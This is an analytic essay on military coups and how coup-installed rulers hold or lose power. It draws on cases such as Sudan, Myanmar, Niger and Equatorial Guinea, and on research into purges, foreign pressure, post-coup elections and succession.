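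The generals' motives are less certain than the sequence of events. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo commanded the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force that Bashir had relied on for protection. Dagalo later claimed to have refused when Bashir wanted to use violence against the protesters, and he had an obvious interest in saying so. But the generals' decision to abandon Bashir fits the pattern in which commanders give up a ruler to keep their forces from fighting each other.

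The new junta's forces were willing to fire to keep their own commanders in power. On 3 June 2019, led by the Rapid Support Forces, they cleared the same camp and killed more than 100 people, according to a Sudanese doctors' group. Military rule continued after the security forces' refusal in April ended Bashir's thirty years in power. Burhan agreed in August to share power with civilians, then removed them in a coup in October 2021.

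### Myanmar since 2021

General Min Aung Hlaing overthrew Myanmar's elected government on 1 February 2021, and within days hundreds of thousands of people were protesting. Civil servants, doctors and railway workers went on strike. Security forces first used water cannon and rubber bullets, then live ammunition. On 27 March, the day of the army's annual parade, they killed more than 100 people.

The country's economy also shrank by about 18 percent in the year to September 2021, the World Bank estimated. By Zhu's estimate, corrected for units, a fall of that size raises a leader's yearly risk of removal by about 45 percent. For a typical coup-installed leader, that would mean an increase from 7.5 to about 11 percent, so the junta leader's survival is less surprising than the size of the slump might make it seem. The junta also kept earning foreign currency from natural gas, and Krishnarajan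 found that this kind of income protects autocrats.

Police officers who escaped to India in March 2021 told journalists that they had disobeyed orders to shoot protesters. Several thousand soldiers and police deserted over the following years, but mostly alone or in small groups. No large unit changed sides, so the refusals did not become a cascade in the sense of the earlier example.

Army life made refusal harder than it was in Khartoum. Many soldiers live with their families in closed compounds, where commanders can watch them and punish their relatives. The army runs its own businesses, schools and hospitals, so a deserter loses far more than his pay. The infantry divisions that the junta brought into the cities had fought for years against ethnic minorities in the border regions. These troops had less in common with the protesters, and many had already taken part in killings for which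 a new government might prosecute them.

Shooting cleared the streets but did not end the opposition. Many protesters took up arms, some with training from ethnic armed groups. A rebel offensive that began in October 2023 captured dozens of towns and, in August 2024, a regional army headquarters. Min Aung Hlaing kept his position and held elections in stages from December 2025 to January 2026, in areas the army controlled. The army's party won. The army began conscription in 2024 to replace its losses, so its ranks now include young men who might have been in the crowds in 2021 and are probably less willing to fire on protesters in future.

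## Foreign pressure and the return to elections

Foreign armies rarely overthrow autocrats, but since the Cold War ended, foreign governments have often made new juntas hold elections or lose money, and many have held elections. This pressure can help officers who already want to give up power prevail over colleagues who would rather govern.

### Elections after coups since 1960

In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Marinov and Goemans found that the great majority of successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. They count an election as competitive if opposition is legal, several parties can take part and the leader's own office is at stake. The table uses figures from *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), a draft of the same study that covers 210 coups. Their list includes some rebel takeovers, which Powell and Thyne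 leave out.

| | 1960–1990 | 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 167 | 43 |
| Competitive election within five years | 25% | 74% |
| Coup leader out of power after the election | 78% | 76% |
| Monitored elections that observers judged free of fraud | no data | 82% |

Roughly 20 percent of the earlier coups and 56 percent of the later ones led within five years to an election that left the coup leader out of power. These estimates, which come from multiplying the second and third rows, are rough because the third row also covers elections held more than five years after the coup, and because some coup leaders had already left power before the vote.

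Goemans and Marinov contrast two coups in which officers removed an unpopular government. The Greek colonels who seized power in 1967 ruled until 1974, when their intervention in Cyprus failed and brought Greece close to war with Turkey. Malian officers overthrew Moussa Traoré in March 1991, after he had refused reforms and his forces had fired on protesters. The officers handed power to an elected president in June 1992.

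### Aid and the plotter's choice

Goemans and Marinov attribute the change mainly to Western aid. During the Cold War, Western governments often tolerated a friendly dictator for fear of losing his country to the Soviet side. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they had less reason to, and poor countries lost their main alternative source of aid. Goemans (2014) writes in *A coup for democracy?* that a junta that refused to hold elections then risked having no money to pay its troops.

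Their model follows a plotter through two decisions. Let *a* be the chance that his coup succeeds and *b* the chance that he can then stay in power without elections. Staying in power is worth 1 to him, the policies of an elected government are worth *m*, and leaving the present government alone is worth *s*. Failure at either stage is worth nothing. Then:

- after a successful coup, he keeps power if *b* > *m*, and otherwise calls elections
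- he attempts the coup if *a* × (the larger of *b* and *m*) > *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.5, *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.3. If *b* is 0.7, a coup is worth 0.35 to the plotter, which is more than *s*, so he attempts it and keeps power. If donors reduce *b* to 0.4 by threatening to cut aid, he would call elections after a coup, because *m* is now higher than *b*. The coup is then worth only 0.25, which is less than *s*, so he doesn't attempt it. A plotter who dislikes the present government more, with *s* at 0.2, would still attempt the coup and then hold elections.

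Foreign pressure therefore shortens military rule by making some juntas leave sooner and by deterring some officers who wanted to rule for decades from trying. The rise from 25 to 74 percent combines both effects, so it overstates how much pressure changes the behaviour of a junta already in power.

Goemans and Marinov estimated the chance that a country without a competitive election since its last coup would hold one in a given year. In 1991–2001, the chance was 12 percent for countries that depended little on Western aid and 30 percent for those that depended on it heavily. If those chances stayed constant, 47 percent of the first group and 83 percent of the second would hold a competitive election within five years. For 1960–1990, they found no relationship between aid and the chance of an election.

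The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The 12 and 30 percent are for countries where aid's share of national income is two standard deviations below and above the average. In the full sample the average is 9.3 percent and the standard deviation is 12.8 points, so if the estimates use those values, the low end is below zero, which no country in the data had. A more realistic comparison is between no aid and aid worth 20 percent of national income. By the paper's coefficient, that increase multiplies the yearly odds of an election by about 1.7 (exp(2.711 × 0.2)).

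The earlier estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95 percent interval, about −3.6 to 3.1, includes the later estimate of 2.7. The data are therefore compatible with aid having had the same effect during the Cold War, when few donors asked for elections. An equal effect in both periods would suggest that the cause was some other feature of poor, aid-dependent countries rather than donors' demands.

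Donors' behaviour supports the explanation more firmly. On average, Western aid did not change after coups before 1991, but it fell by 20 percent after later ones. Countries that held elections were better placed to recover it. In Niger in 1999, Major Daouda Malam Wanké's presidential guard killed the president. Aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget, and Wanké promised the European Union early elections when he asked for aid. Niger elected a president that November.

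### Whether coups open the way to democracy

A country can hold a competitive election without becoming a democracy. Chacha and Powell's *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (2016) found that only 16 to 25 percent of regimes were democratic five years after a coup between 1950 and 2010, depending on which of four classifications of democracy was used.

Thyne and Powell, in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, nevertheless see coups against autocrats as an opportunity for democracy, partly because most coups do not happen in democracies. They found that an authoritarian regime was about twice as likely to become a democracy if it had recently had a coup. They argue that a new leader needs legitimacy and a working economy, and that elections help with both. They also count failed coups, which may frighten a ruler into negotiating his exit before the next attempt.

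Geddes, Frantz and Wright, with George Derpanopoulos, studied 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015 and reached a less hopeful conclusion. The table shows what followed successful coups against dictators.

| Outcome | 1950–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy within two years | 14% | 40% |
| A new dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| The same regime under a new leader | 32% | 10% |

(The rows come from slightly different counts, so the first column adds up to more than 100.) Democracy became much more common, but it mostly replaced reshuffles, and half of the recent coups still put a new group of autocrats in power.

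They then compared each regime's years just after a coup with its other years. Since 1990, a recent coup has raised the yearly chance that a new dictatorship would replace the old one by 27 percentage points, but it has had no clear effect on the chance of democracy. Michael Miller objected that this method leaves out regimes so brief that all their years came just after a coup. There were 16 of these after 1989, and eight gave way to democracy, including the junta that ruled Niger in 2010–11. When different periods in the same country are compared, recent coups are associated with more democratisation, as Derpanopoulos and his co-authors had reported in an appendix. But in four of the eight cases, the country was only regaining a democracy that the coup itself had ended.

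Much of this dispute is about what to compare. Thyne and Powell report a relative change in the chance of democratisation, and doubling a yearly chance of 2 percent, for example, raises it only to 4 percent. Derpanopoulos et al. report that a new dictatorship is the most likely result, and both findings can be true. Causation is harder to judge because military regimes are prone to both coups and democratisation. Thyne and Powell's result disappeared when Derpanopoulos et al. controlled for military rule.

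Their evidence on repression supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Repression was higher in the year after a coup that created a new dictatorship than in the year before it. But when they counted the civilians government forces killed in the 12 months before and after 49 coup attempts since 1990, the typical change was zero. A few cases were much worse. In Guinea in September 2009, nine months after a coup, security forces killed more than 150 protesters.

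Averages may also hide differences between types of coup. Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, identified 77 mass uprisings against autocrats between 1945 and 2014, each with at least 50,000 participants or 3 percent of the population. Officers staged coups during 22 of these uprisings, and all 22 coups succeeded. They argue that senior officers usually lead such coups and sacrifice the ruler to save the rest of the regime, as in Egypt in 2011. They found that continued instability and illiberal politics followed. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, find that coups led by top army officers seldom open the way to democracy, while coups led by lower ranks sometimes do.

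Burkina Faso is one exception. Officers took over there during an uprising in October 2014, and the country elected a civilian president 13 months later. But if senior officers all want to keep the regime, donors have no dissenting faction to support, and the likely result is an election the officers can control.

### How pressure reaches the ruler

When donors cut aid to a government that depends on them for its budget, it soon has trouble paying salaries, including those of its enforcers. Donors can act quickly because they control the money, but the threat fails if someone else replaces it. After Egypt's army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered $12 billion, according to Oxford University Press (2016). That was about nine times Washington's yearly military aid of $1.3 billion, so the United States could not have put much pressure on the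 generals by withholding its aid.

The United States also withheld little aid from Egypt. American law bars most aid to a country whose army has deposed an elected head of government, but the Obama administration avoided deciding whether Egypt had had a coup. It suspended some deliveries and later resumed them. The law also does not cover a counter-coup against a junta, because a junta's head is not an elected leader. Thyne (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, finds that foreign governments strongly affect how democratic a coup-born regime becomes, so they can help a general as much as hurt him.

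Hurting a whole country's economy through broad sanctions is a weak way to remove its ruler. By Zhu's corrected estimate, even losing the five points of growth that Tucker and Aya attribute to a coup would raise a leader's yearly risk of removal by at most about a tenth of its previous level. Sanctions can also enrich the ruling elite. During the embargo on Haiti after the 1991 coup, officers profited from smuggled fuel while most Haitians became poorer.

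Financial sanctions are more precise, because they can stop a government from using its own accounts. In January 2022 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the state's assets after the junta proposed to stay in power for several more years. Mali missed debt payments. In July ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in return for a promise of elections by early 2024, but the junta later postponed the elections indefinitely. A ruler can easily make such a promise, and neighbours may be reluctant to impose sanctions again once they have ended.

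The African Union, which includes nearly every African state, usually suspends members after a coup. This takes away the junta's seat and some of its standing with lenders and donors. Chacha and Powell cite work by Issaka Souaré, who credits the union's penalties with shortening the rule of governments installed by coups. But the union applies its rules unevenly. Its charter on democracy bars people who took power unconstitutionally from running in the elections held to restore constitutional order. Yet it readmitted Egypt in 2014 after the coup's leader, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, won the presidency, and Gabon in 2025 after Brice Oligui Nguema did the same. It did not suspend Chad after the military took power there in 2021.

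Trade can push a junta out even if no foreign government acts. Chacha and Powell studied more than 200 coups and found that how much a country traded and how much of its money people kept in banks rather than in cash predicted democratisation better than the usual explanations. Keeping money in banks indicates that people trust contracts. Investors and trading partners leave if they doubt that soldiers will enforce contracts, and business owners and officers with money at stake then want a civilian government. In Côte d'Ivoire, which had a coup in 1999, income per head fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000. The coup leader, General Robert Guéï, held an election in October 2000, claimed victory, and fled when crowds protested against him.

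This mechanism is probably weaker in countries that depend on oil or minerals. Buyers of crude need a secure field and a pipeline more than reliable courts, and most of the payment goes straight to the government.

A credible threat of invasion works because soldiers have little reason to die for a ruler who is about to lose to a much stronger force. Haiti's junta under General Raoul Cédras survived three years of sanctions, but on 18 September 1994, with American paratroopers already in the air, it agreed to leave. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since his coup in 1994, lost the election of December 2016 and refused to go. ECOWAS troops, mostly Senegalese, crossed the border in January 2017, the Gambian army chief said his men would not fight them, and Jammeh went into exile within days.

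### ECOWAS and Niger

ECOWAS tried almost all of these measures at once against General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. Four days later, ECOWAS leaders gave Tchiani one week to restore Bazoum and said they might use force. They closed their borders and stopped financial transactions with Niger, and froze the state's assets at the regional central bank. Nigeria cut off the electricity exports that had supplied most of Niger's power. The European Union and France suspended aid.

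The threat of invasion failed first. Niger has more than 100 times the area of The Gambia, and its soldiers had not refused to fight. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under juntas, said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, but its senate urged the president to find another way. The junta also held Bazoum, so an attack might have led to his death. After the deadline passed on 6 August, ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare but never sent it.

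The financial measures damaged the economy. Food prices rose, the junta cut planned spending for 2023 by 40 percent, and by February 2024 it had missed about $500 million in debt payments. But Tchiani could blame foreigners for the hardship, and large crowds rallied against France and ECOWAS. In September 2023 the three juntas signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States, and in January 2024 they announced they were leaving ECOWAS.

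That put pressure on the bloc instead, because it now risked losing three members. In February 2024 it lifted most of the sanctions on humanitarian grounds, although Tchiani had neither released Bazoum nor set an election date. Russian military instructors arrived in April, as American troops prepared to leave. The same month, China's state oil company agreed to advance Niger $400 million against future oil sales. The three countries left ECOWAS in January 2025. In March Tchiani took the oath for a renewable five-year term, although he had proposed in August 2023 to leave power within three years.

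Two earlier juntas in Niger had given up power quickly. Wanké handed over to an elected president within nine months, and General Salou Djibo, who took power in February 2010, did so in 14 months after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. New foreign partners and oil income explain part of the contrast with Tchiani, and the plotters' aims may explain as much. Wanké overthrew a strongman who had himself come to power by coup, and Djibo overthrew a president who had illegally extended his term, so both could expect voters to prefer what came next. Tchiani overthrew a president whom voters had chosen two years earlier. In Goemans and Marinov's terms, he had little to gain from elections and good reason to try to govern without them.

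Foreign support did not protect him from his own army, as the attempted counter-coup of August 2026 showed.

### Elections that coup leaders win

Goemans and Marinov ended their main analysis in 2001 because the war on terror and China's growing presence in poor countries might have changed how aid worked. Events since 2020 seem to justify this concern, though the share of juntas that hold elections may not have changed much.

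Counting Chad's, five of the coups since 2020 took place at least five years before October 2026. Three of them (Myanmar, Chad and Guinea) led to multiparty elections within five years. Five cases are too few to distinguish this 60 percent rate from the earlier 74 percent. Myanmar's vote is a doubtful inclusion because the junta had dissolved the party that won the previous election. Of the more recent juntas, Gabon's held an election within 20 months, but those in Burkina Faso and Niger extended their rule without one.

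The change in who wins is clearer. In all four of these elections, the coup leader or, in Myanmar, the army's party won. From 1991 to 2004, the coup leader remained in power after only about a quarter of post-coup elections. If that rate still held and the cases were independent, the probability of four such results would be about 0.3 percent (0.24^4). Guinea's transitional charter had barred junta members from standing, but a new constitution removed the ban in September 2025, three months before the vote.

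Donors and regional bodies usually accepted the elections they had asked for, so a general who expects to control the result can satisfy them without giving up power. In the model, control over the result raises the value of calling elections from *m* to nearly 1. Pressure for elections then no longer deters officers who want to rule, and may help them, because holding an election can end their isolation.

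Western governments have also lost some of their leverage. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and threatening to cut aid has less effect on a government that has already lost it. Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau had coups a few months later. Guinea-Bissau's junta set a one-year transition, which ends in November 2026.

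## Why some coup rulers stayed for decades

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. General Tchiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard for 12 years when his men detained the president in July 2023. But a weak guard leaves a ruler exposed to the army, rebel groups and crowds. In Zhu's data, only about one coup-installed leader in ten lasted 20 years.

Coup rulers who stayed for decades usually combined several methods of keeping power. They purged rivals, set up armed units to watch one another, gave posts to relatives, built parties and paid their allies. Each method reduces one threat to the ruler but tends to increase another.

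### Purges

A purge replaces officers who could lead a coup with more loyal ones, but officers who see it coming may strike first. Uganda's President Milton Obote tried to sideline his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours it had arrested both the new chief and Sharif.

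Many purges succeed even though everyone in the regime can see them. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, explains this with a model in which officers compare a coup today with a coup later. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed today and *p*₂ the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left the officers alone. A purge of size *c* cuts the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers still have friends in their old units. Then:

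- the officers strike at once if *p*₁ > *p*₂/(1 + *c*)
- the largest purge they will tolerate is *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding today and a 50 percent chance later. The ruler can carry out a purge that cuts the later chance to 20 percent. The officers accept it because a coup today would be no more likely to succeed than one later. If a coup already had a 50 percent chance today, any purge would provoke one.

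A purge lets the ruler pay the officers less, because he only has to give them what they could expect from a coup. If winning power is worth 80 to them, that is 40 before the purge and 16 after it, so he purges if doing so costs him less than the 24 he saves. This implies that rulers purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, because a purge turns the officers' passing weakness into a lasting one.

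Sudduth argues that a successful coup creates such a period, because the new ruler's show of strength deters challengers, but only for a while. He therefore has reason to remove potential rivals early, even the people who put him in power. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and then dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, seized the capital in July 1971, but loyal troops defeated him within three days and Nimeiry had him executed.

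This safe period seems to conflict with the coup trap. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) also describes the early years of personalist rule as unstable, because the ruler has not yet removed his rivals. These accounts can all be true if the safe period is short. In Sudduth and Bell's estimates, the extra danger to rulers who had displaced a colleague became clear only after their first two years. Some new rulers get less time than that, or none, as when Damiba fell in Burkina Faso after eight months.

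To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to record military purges under 438 leaders in 111 autocracies between 1969 and 2003. She found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10 percent, and reports strong support for her predictions. In *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (2017), she estimated the risk of a coup from several indicators and again found that rulers took fewer precautions as the risk rose. Her purge data include dismissals of suspected plotters, which should make purges more common when the risk is high, so the opposite result is more convincing. But a successful purge also lowers the risk, which could explain part of the pattern.

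A failed coup should open the same opportunity, because it also shows that the ruler's side is stronger. Sudduth's doctoral thesis, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013, under the surname Koga), makes this argument about officers. Bokobza, Krishnarajan and co-authors tested a similar idea about civilians in *The Morning After* (2022), using data on more than 23,000 ministers in 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016. They found that rulers replaced more ministers after a failed coup. Senior ministers and those in charge of defence or diplomacy were most at risk, while long-serving ministers and the ruler's political allies were safer.

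*Replication of The Morning After* (Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced these results exactly, and most of them held when the replicators changed the statistical methods. But in the model with the most control variables, the effect of failed coups was no longer significant once they added measures of rival armed forces. When they replaced failed coups with an estimate of coup risk, the link to dismissals held in comparisons within each country but disappeared when they compared each leader only with himself.

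Oswald and colleagues estimated coup risk largely from how recent and how frequent past coups were. The years they rated as risky therefore include the aftermath of coups, when Sudduth expects rulers to purge. So the within-country link between higher risk and more dismissals may not be evidence against Sudduth.

### Whether purges lengthen a ruler's tenure

Many of the longest-serving dictators betrayed the allies who had brought them to power. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, argues that this helped them last. A ruler who keeps his allies content by sharing power and money stays in office only until a setback disappoints them. One who breaks their power is at greater risk at first, but if he survives, no group around him can organise a coup. McGovern adds that purges destroy trust between allies, and that the replacements depend on the ruler for everything they have.

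In Svolik's data for 1946 to 2008, about 10 percent of dictators stayed in power for 20 years or longer. The median tenure was three and a half years and the mean was 7.2 years.

Comparing the tenures of rulers who did and did not purge makes purging look safer than it is. A ruler who lasts 30 years has more time to purge than one who lasts three. If officers overthrow a ruler as soon as he moves against them, as Amin did to Obote, he may be counted as a ruler who never purged. McGovern measures purges by yearly cabinet turnover, which also rises when a ruler dismisses ministers for incompetence.

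In autocracies from 1950 to 2004, purges of insiders were associated with a higher risk of coups. This is compatible with McGovern's argument, since a purge could be dangerous in the short run and still protect rulers who survive it. A better test would compare rulers who had already been in office for the same length of time and track them from that point. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) suggest that dismissing powerful officers may also discourage public unrest by showing what the regime can do to its enemies.

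### Rival armed units

A ruler can also divide his forces so that no commander can take the capital alone. He sets up a presidential guard, an armed police force or a militia outside the army's chain of command. Their members have reason to fight an army coup because the winners would probably disband the units. Rival units also make it harder for plotters to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh saw as the main task in a coup.

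Erica De Bruin studied this practice in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over about 50 years. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such units. But regular officers resent a new force that takes money and status from them, and creating one can provoke a coup.

A ruler can still lower his risk of losing power by creating a rival force, even if it angers officers into attempting more coups. Suppose, as an invented example, that he faces a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of the attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 5 percent. If a rival force halves the success rate but raises the chance of an attempt to 15 percent, his risk falls to 3.75 percent. Attempts would have to double to cancel the benefit. The anger probably comes first, though, since a new unit provokes officers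 before it can fight them.

De Bruin found that keeping rival armed units can also lead to civil war, because the fighting can escalate when they resist a coup. Sudan's war is between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, which Bashir had used as a counterweight to the army.

Divided forces may also be worse at fighting rebels. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, notes that coup-proofing weakens the regular army but often leaves the ruler with well-armed special units. He should be able to use these against an insurgency, but if he also fears a coup, he keeps them near the capital, which makes it easier for rebels to start elsewhere. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, describes the general problem that protection against insiders may expose a ruler to outsiders. Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965, survived for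 decades with favoured guards and a neglected army. When rebels marched on the capital in 1996 and 1997, most of that army fled or looted.

### Relatives and members of the same ethnic group

Rulers often give the most sensitive commands to relatives or members of their own ethnic group. These people would probably lose their posts, and perhaps their lives, if the ruler fell, so they have less reason to join a plot. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein accused rivals of plotting and gave their posts to relatives and others from around Tikrit, his home area.

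Rulers who appoint for loyalty give up some competence. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that an able deputy is more dangerous to a ruler because he is better at judging when a plot will succeed. A ruler who fears a plot may therefore prefer a mediocre deputy.

Excluding other groups creates enemies too. Philip Roessler, in *The Enemy Within* (2011), found that when African rulers shut ethnic rivals out of government, those rivals became less likely to stage a coup but more likely to start a civil war. Kristen Harkness, in *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016), found that African rulers who tried to build armies from their own group often provoked coups by officers who expected to lose their careers. An ethnic army may protect a ruler once he has it, but he risks a coup while building it.

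A ruler's relatives can also be rivals, because they have the access and the family name to replace him. Syria's Hafez al-Assad had to dismiss senior officers loyal to his brother Rifaat. In Equatorial Guinea in 1979, President Francisco Macías Nguema lost power to a nephew he had placed in the defence ministry.

### A ruling party

A party gives a ruler supporters outside the army. It can bring crowds into the streets, report on disloyal officials and offer ambitious people a career that depends on the regime's survival. Geddes argues in *Party Creation as an Autocratic Survival Strategy* (2008) that rulers who came from the army build parties partly as a counterweight to their fellow officers.

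Zhu found that leaders of dominant-party regimes were safer than personalist leaders. Founding a party would help a coup ruler less than that difference implies, because some of the dominant parties had won elections or wars before they ruled, and because a ruler has to be fairly secure before he can build a party.

Parties and legislatures let members of the ruling group complain, bargain and watch the ruler, so insiders have less need to replace him by force. These institutions offer nothing to people who want to destroy the whole regime. Sudduth's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* reports that more than 62 percent of coups between 1946 and 2010 changed the regime, and concludes that such institutions do less against coups than scholars had believed. If a party halved the risk of the remaining 38 percent and had no effect on coups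 that change the regime, it would cut the total risk by only about 19 percent.

Sudduth and Bell's count of how autocrats fell puts the share of coups that changed the regime lower, at 44 percent, presumably because it covers a different set of coups. At that share, the same party would cut the risk by 28 percent.

### Spending resource income on allies

In one group of theories, allies support a ruler for as long as he pays them. McGovern describes the version by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which the ruler has a large advantage over any challenger. He has already paid his allies, but nobody knows whether a challenger who promises the same money would keep his word. In the simplest form of the theory, the ruler would never lose power. In practice, his income falls, and allies who receive less may conclude that he is keeping more for himself.

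Oil money suits this method because it doesn't depend on taxpayers. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Silje Aslaksen's *Oil and Political Survival* (2013) found that oil wealth went with longer spells in office in autocracies and partly democratic countries, but not in democracies. Mineral wealth in general went with shorter ones. One likely reason is that rebels can't easily seize offshore oil, while small groups can capture some kinds of mine.

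Resource money also makes the ruler's office more attractive to others, and the protection it gives may end when the oil runs out. Purges and rival armed units don't depend on the world oil price in the same way, though the ruler still has to pay the guards.

### Obiang's 47 years in power

Teodoro Obiang Nguema, who overthrew his uncle Macías on 3 August 1979, has used all of these methods. Pulse Ghana's *6 African leaders who have stayed in power* (2026) lists him as Africa's longest-serving president. Infobae's *El dictador que ganó todas las elecciones* (2026) reports that before the coup he trained at a Spanish military academy and ran Black Beach, the capital's notorious prison. On 29 September 1979, a firing squad shot Macías and six others less than five hours after they were sentenced.

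Obiang came from the centre of the old regime, and a researcher quoted by Infobae sees his junta as a continuation of it. His coup therefore looks like a reshuffle, and a ruler who takes power that way faces about twice the usual odds of another reshuffling coup. He brought in several hundred Moroccan soldiers as a guard, a large force in a country whose own army had perhaps 2,000 men. This eased the protector's dilemma because foreign soldiers could defend him but could hardly govern in his place. During the 1980s his courts convicted officers and officials of taking part in several alleged plots.

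Obiang replaced the military government with a civilian one in 1982 and founded a ruling party in 1986. Other parties could compete from 1996, but most of the opposition withdrew from that year's election and alleged fraud. He has won every presidential election with more than 93 percent of the official vote. In 2023 his government dissolved an opposition party whose leader received a 29-year prison sentence.

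Oil became important to Equatorial Guinea only in the mid-1990s, so it cannot explain Teodoro Obiang's first 15 years or so in power, though it paid for much of his later rule. In 2004 investigators for the US Senate reported that Riggs Bank in Washington had held up to $700 million for the government, its officials and their families. The same year, Zimbabwean police arrested a planeload of mercenaries on their way to overthrow him. His relatives have held many of the main posts, and his son Teodorín is vice-president.

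One case cannot show which method mattered most, especially one chosen because the ruler lasted. Macías had also appointed relatives and banned rival parties, but he was overthrown after 11 years. The order of events does suggest that the guard and the early trials mattered before the party and the oil. Obiang turned 84 in June. Oil output is now falling, according to Diarra (2026) in *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026*, so the money for allies may run short at about the time the country needs a new president.

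### Death in office

Rulers who have stayed for decades mostly lose power in different ways from those who fall early. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of 123 autocracies between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. The table compares those who had ruled for at least 20 years with the 773 autocrats in Sudduth and Bell's data.

| How the ruler left | All 773 autocrats, 1950–2016 | In power 20 years or more, 1992–2019 | Personalist rulers among these |
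|---|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 7% | 31% | 40% |
| Mass protest | 4% | 24% | 20% |
| Coup | 19% | 10% | under 10% |

The gap in coups is partly a matter of definition, because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a removal by generals as a removal by protest if large crowds were in the streets. Even so, an old strongman has less to fear from his own circle than a new one, and half of the long-serving personalist rulers aged 65 or over died in office.

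These rulers' regimes usually outlast them. *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, Good Authority, 2016) covers 79 autocrats who died of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

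Comparing a ruler's death with other ways of leaving office makes death look especially harmless, because the other exits include coups and revolts, some of which end the regime by definition. It is fairer to compare the years after a death with ordinary years. If half of autocratic regimes end within 14 years and the risk of collapse is constant, about 5 percent fall in any one year and 22 percent in any five. After a ruler's death, 13 percent fell within one year and 24 percent within five. Deaths therefore seem to hasten some collapses without adding many. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because these rulers had been in power for 16 years on average and their regimes were probably sturdier than most.

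Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain the calm after a ruler's death by the interests of the people who had supported him until the end. They could all lose their privileges in a fight over his job, so they agree on a replacement. Agreeing is harder without a party, an army or a royal family to settle the matter. Highly personalised regimes collapsed after 22 percent of deaths, compared with 6 percent for regimes that had such institutions.

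Two coup rulers in West Africa died in office, and only one of their regimes survived. When Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo died in 2005, after 38 years in power, the army installed his son Faure, who still leads the country. Lansana Conté of Guinea took power in 1984, and his forces killed at least 30 protesters in 2007. When he died in December 2008, junior officers staged a coup within hours.

A ruler could reduce the danger by naming an heir, but most avoid it. An heir can gather supporters and take over early, and the choice may anger those he passes over. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan chose his successor in 2019 and stayed head of the security council. In January 2022 the successor used protests to remove him from that post and arrest his intelligence chief. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 after he appeared to be preparing the presidency for his wife.

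Democracy is unlikely to follow a very long reign, however the reign ends. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the country was a democracy a year later in 24 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent after shorter reigns.

### If rulers did not age

The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Medicine that slowed ageing would raise the average age of dictators further. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg estimated how it would affect tenure in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He fitted a Cox model to data on political leaders to measure how age changed their chance of losing power, then removed that effect. Without it, the most authoritarian leaders would have ruled for about 16 years on average instead of about 12.

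Sandberg's explanation is that colleagues remove most dictators before ageing ends their rule. Nearly all the extra years would go to rulers who would otherwise have died or weakened in office, because a ruler who loses power to a coup after two years gains nothing from staying young. If these are one in five rulers, the average gain works out to about 20 years for each of them. A commenter on the online post *Forever Leaders* makes a similar point, that not ageing would have done little for a leader murdered after two weeks but probably a lot for Stalin.

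The economist Bryan Caplan thinks death matters much more. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that succession was the main weakness of the most repressive regimes. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died in 1953, and China changed course after Mao Zedong died in 1976. In both countries the successors had served the old leader, and no rebellion or invasion forced them to change. According to the notes to Sandberg's interview on 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged.

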